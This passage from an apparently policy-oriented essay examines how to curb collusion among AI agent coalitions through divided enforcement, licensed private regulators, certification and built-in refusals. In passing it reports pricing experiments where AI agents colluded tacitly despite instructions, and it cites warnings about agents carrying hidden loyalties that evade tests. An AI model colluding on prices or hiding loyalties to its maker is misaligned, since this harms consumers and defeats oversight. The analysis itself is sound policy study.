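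Public criticism may have had some effect on Lido. According to DL News, Vasiliy Shapovalov, who wrote the proposal that Lido voted on, later complained that its developers had missed a huge opportunity while trying to reassure their critics. But such pressure depends on critics who know the system well and whom the developers respect. A buying coalition might not care what outsiders think.

In 2025, Lido gave depositors more power over its decisions. According to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, the more of them signal that they want to withdraw, the longer Lido has to delay a contested change. Nabben and De Filippi, who studied the plan before its adoption, note that it still relies on a human committee to break deadlocks and gives no direct say to people who use Ethereum without depositing anything. A similar veto for members of the residents' coalition wouldn't help the hamlet that receives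 the factory's trucks.

Shapovalov also mentions that, as a last resort, Ethereum's developers could change the network's software to take control of Lido away from its token holders. It isn't clear that the rest of the community would accept this, but the possibility gives Ethereum a common authority that separate coalitions of agents may lack.

### Many enforcers instead of one

Cartel law already divides enforcement among several parties. In the United States, victims can sue a cartel themselves, and private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. Renters sued RealPage, which recommended rents to landlords, almost two years before the Justice Department did. A company that has won over one official may therefore still face action from others.

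This could help with the lobbying problem described earlier, where a provider gains $500 million if it is allowed to exceed the cap and ten million households lose $60 each. If the law let the households sue the provider directly for triple damages, the provider would owe them $1.8 billion. Few people would sue over $60 alone, but their agents could sign them up for a joint lawsuit at very little cost. The cap would have to exempt such lawsuits, since each would itself be a large coalition.

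Plaintiffs still need evidence, and American courts usually require more than proof that competitors behaved alike. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that a new California law protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The law could also help a supermarket chain sue a harmless buying group, whose members might settle because they can't afford a trial.

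Several public authorities can also share enforcement, as federal and state officials do in the United States. Suppose four authorities each have an independent 15% chance of catching an unlawful coalition. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. But if each also wrongly accuses 5% of lawful coalitions, again independently, about 19% of lawful coalitions will be wrongly accused at least once.

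Four authorities are harder to bribe than one only if each can bring a case alone, because a coalition then has to win over all four to be safe. If all four must agree before bringing a case, the coalition needs to win over only one. Either way, a court has to settle conflicts between the authorities, and a coalition that captured the highest court could ignore the rest.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. For personal agents, the government might require that no provider direct more than 20% of any supermarket's trade, and let the private regulators work out how to measure and enforce this.

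A provider might hire the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose securities they rated paid them. Hadfield and Clark therefore want the government to audit the regulators and cancel the licences of those that fail.

How the government pays private regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled a market for private regulators in 2023 and found that paying them only when they catch a violation can backfire. Companies adjust to how closely each regulator watches them, which leaves the regulators with little reason to improve. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators routinely, except when they miss something they should have caught. But the government can find out what the regulators missed only if it can detect some violations itself.

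A lawsuit or licence review can take years, even with several enforcers. Any enforcer could fine a provider long after a boycott ended, but would struggle to stop an hour-long boycott while it was happening.

### Agents that refuse

Refusal by the agents themselves works much faster. A provider could train its agents never to join an irrevocable merger, accept heavy penalties for leaving a coalition, or agree on prices with competing sellers. If Maria's or Tom's agent refuses to fix the price of a translation, there is no agreement for anyone to detect afterwards, which would be extremely difficult for a single private job.

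If 90% of translators' agents refuse price-fixing deals, only 1% of randomly chosen pairs can make one. But translators who want to fix prices will look for permissive agents, or use freely available models and remove the refusal themselves. Clients or payment systems could respond by dealing only with certified agents, but whoever issued the certificates could then shut people out of the market.

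Refusal also works better against explicit promises than against tacit collusion. A landlord's agent can decline an offer to fix rents, but if it learns to match its neighbours' increases, there is no offer to decline. In the pricing experiments, a plain instruction not to collude worked for some models and failed for others. *Collusion Risks* proposes certifying agents instead. It acknowledges the objection that certification could be burdensome and premature while models improve so quickly, but argues that authorities can't rely on punishing violations afterwards if the agents leave no usable evidence.

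Built-in refusals would give providers a great deal of power, especially since three companies dominate the market for AI agents. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) warns that platform companies could use such guardrails to monitor users and block actions in advance, whether or not the rules are legitimate. Skilled users may get around the guardrails, but most people won't. A provider could, for example, allow boycotts of supermarkets but have its agents refuse to join any campaign against the provider itself.

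Kapoor and colleagues prefer agents that answer only to their users and run on the users' own computers or in an encrypted private cloud. They also want public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. These agents would be much harder for a provider to abuse, but a landlord could easily remove a ban on rent-fixing from his own agent. A legislature can't give users complete control over their agents and also guarantee that the agents will refuse certain deals.

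Certifiers could check for self-serving refusals, but some might be hard to find. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to them. A hidden loyalty in millions of personal agents might have no effect until the provider needed it, so ordinary tests could miss it. As with the overseers discussed earlier, having several certifiers would help only if they didn't all rely on the same tools.

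### Speed, capture and detection

The table compares these approaches, with voluntary pledges separate from limits in a protocol because they work so differently.

| Approach | Speed | How someone could capture it | What others must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals unite | Possibly seconds, but too slow if the leader grows fast enough | Buy off enough rivals | Each coalition's size and alliances |
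| Protocol limit | Automatic | Win over the people who can change the protocol | Which groups have the same owner |
| Voluntary pledge | Depends on the coalition | The coalition already decides whether to comply | Whether it keeps its promise |
| Divided enforcement | Months or years | Win over every enforcer that can act alone, or the final court | An agreement or its effects |
| Built-in refusal | Immediate | Win over a few providers or certifiers | Altered agents, hidden loyalties and tacit collusion |

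Protocol limits and built-in refusals are fast because nobody has to approve each decision. For the same reason, a bad rule or a corrupt change could affect millions of households before a court heard the first complaint. Lawsuits are too slow to stop a coalition that forms and disbands within an hour, but they could work against a provider that keeps abusing its refusals, because the provider will still exist when the case reaches court.
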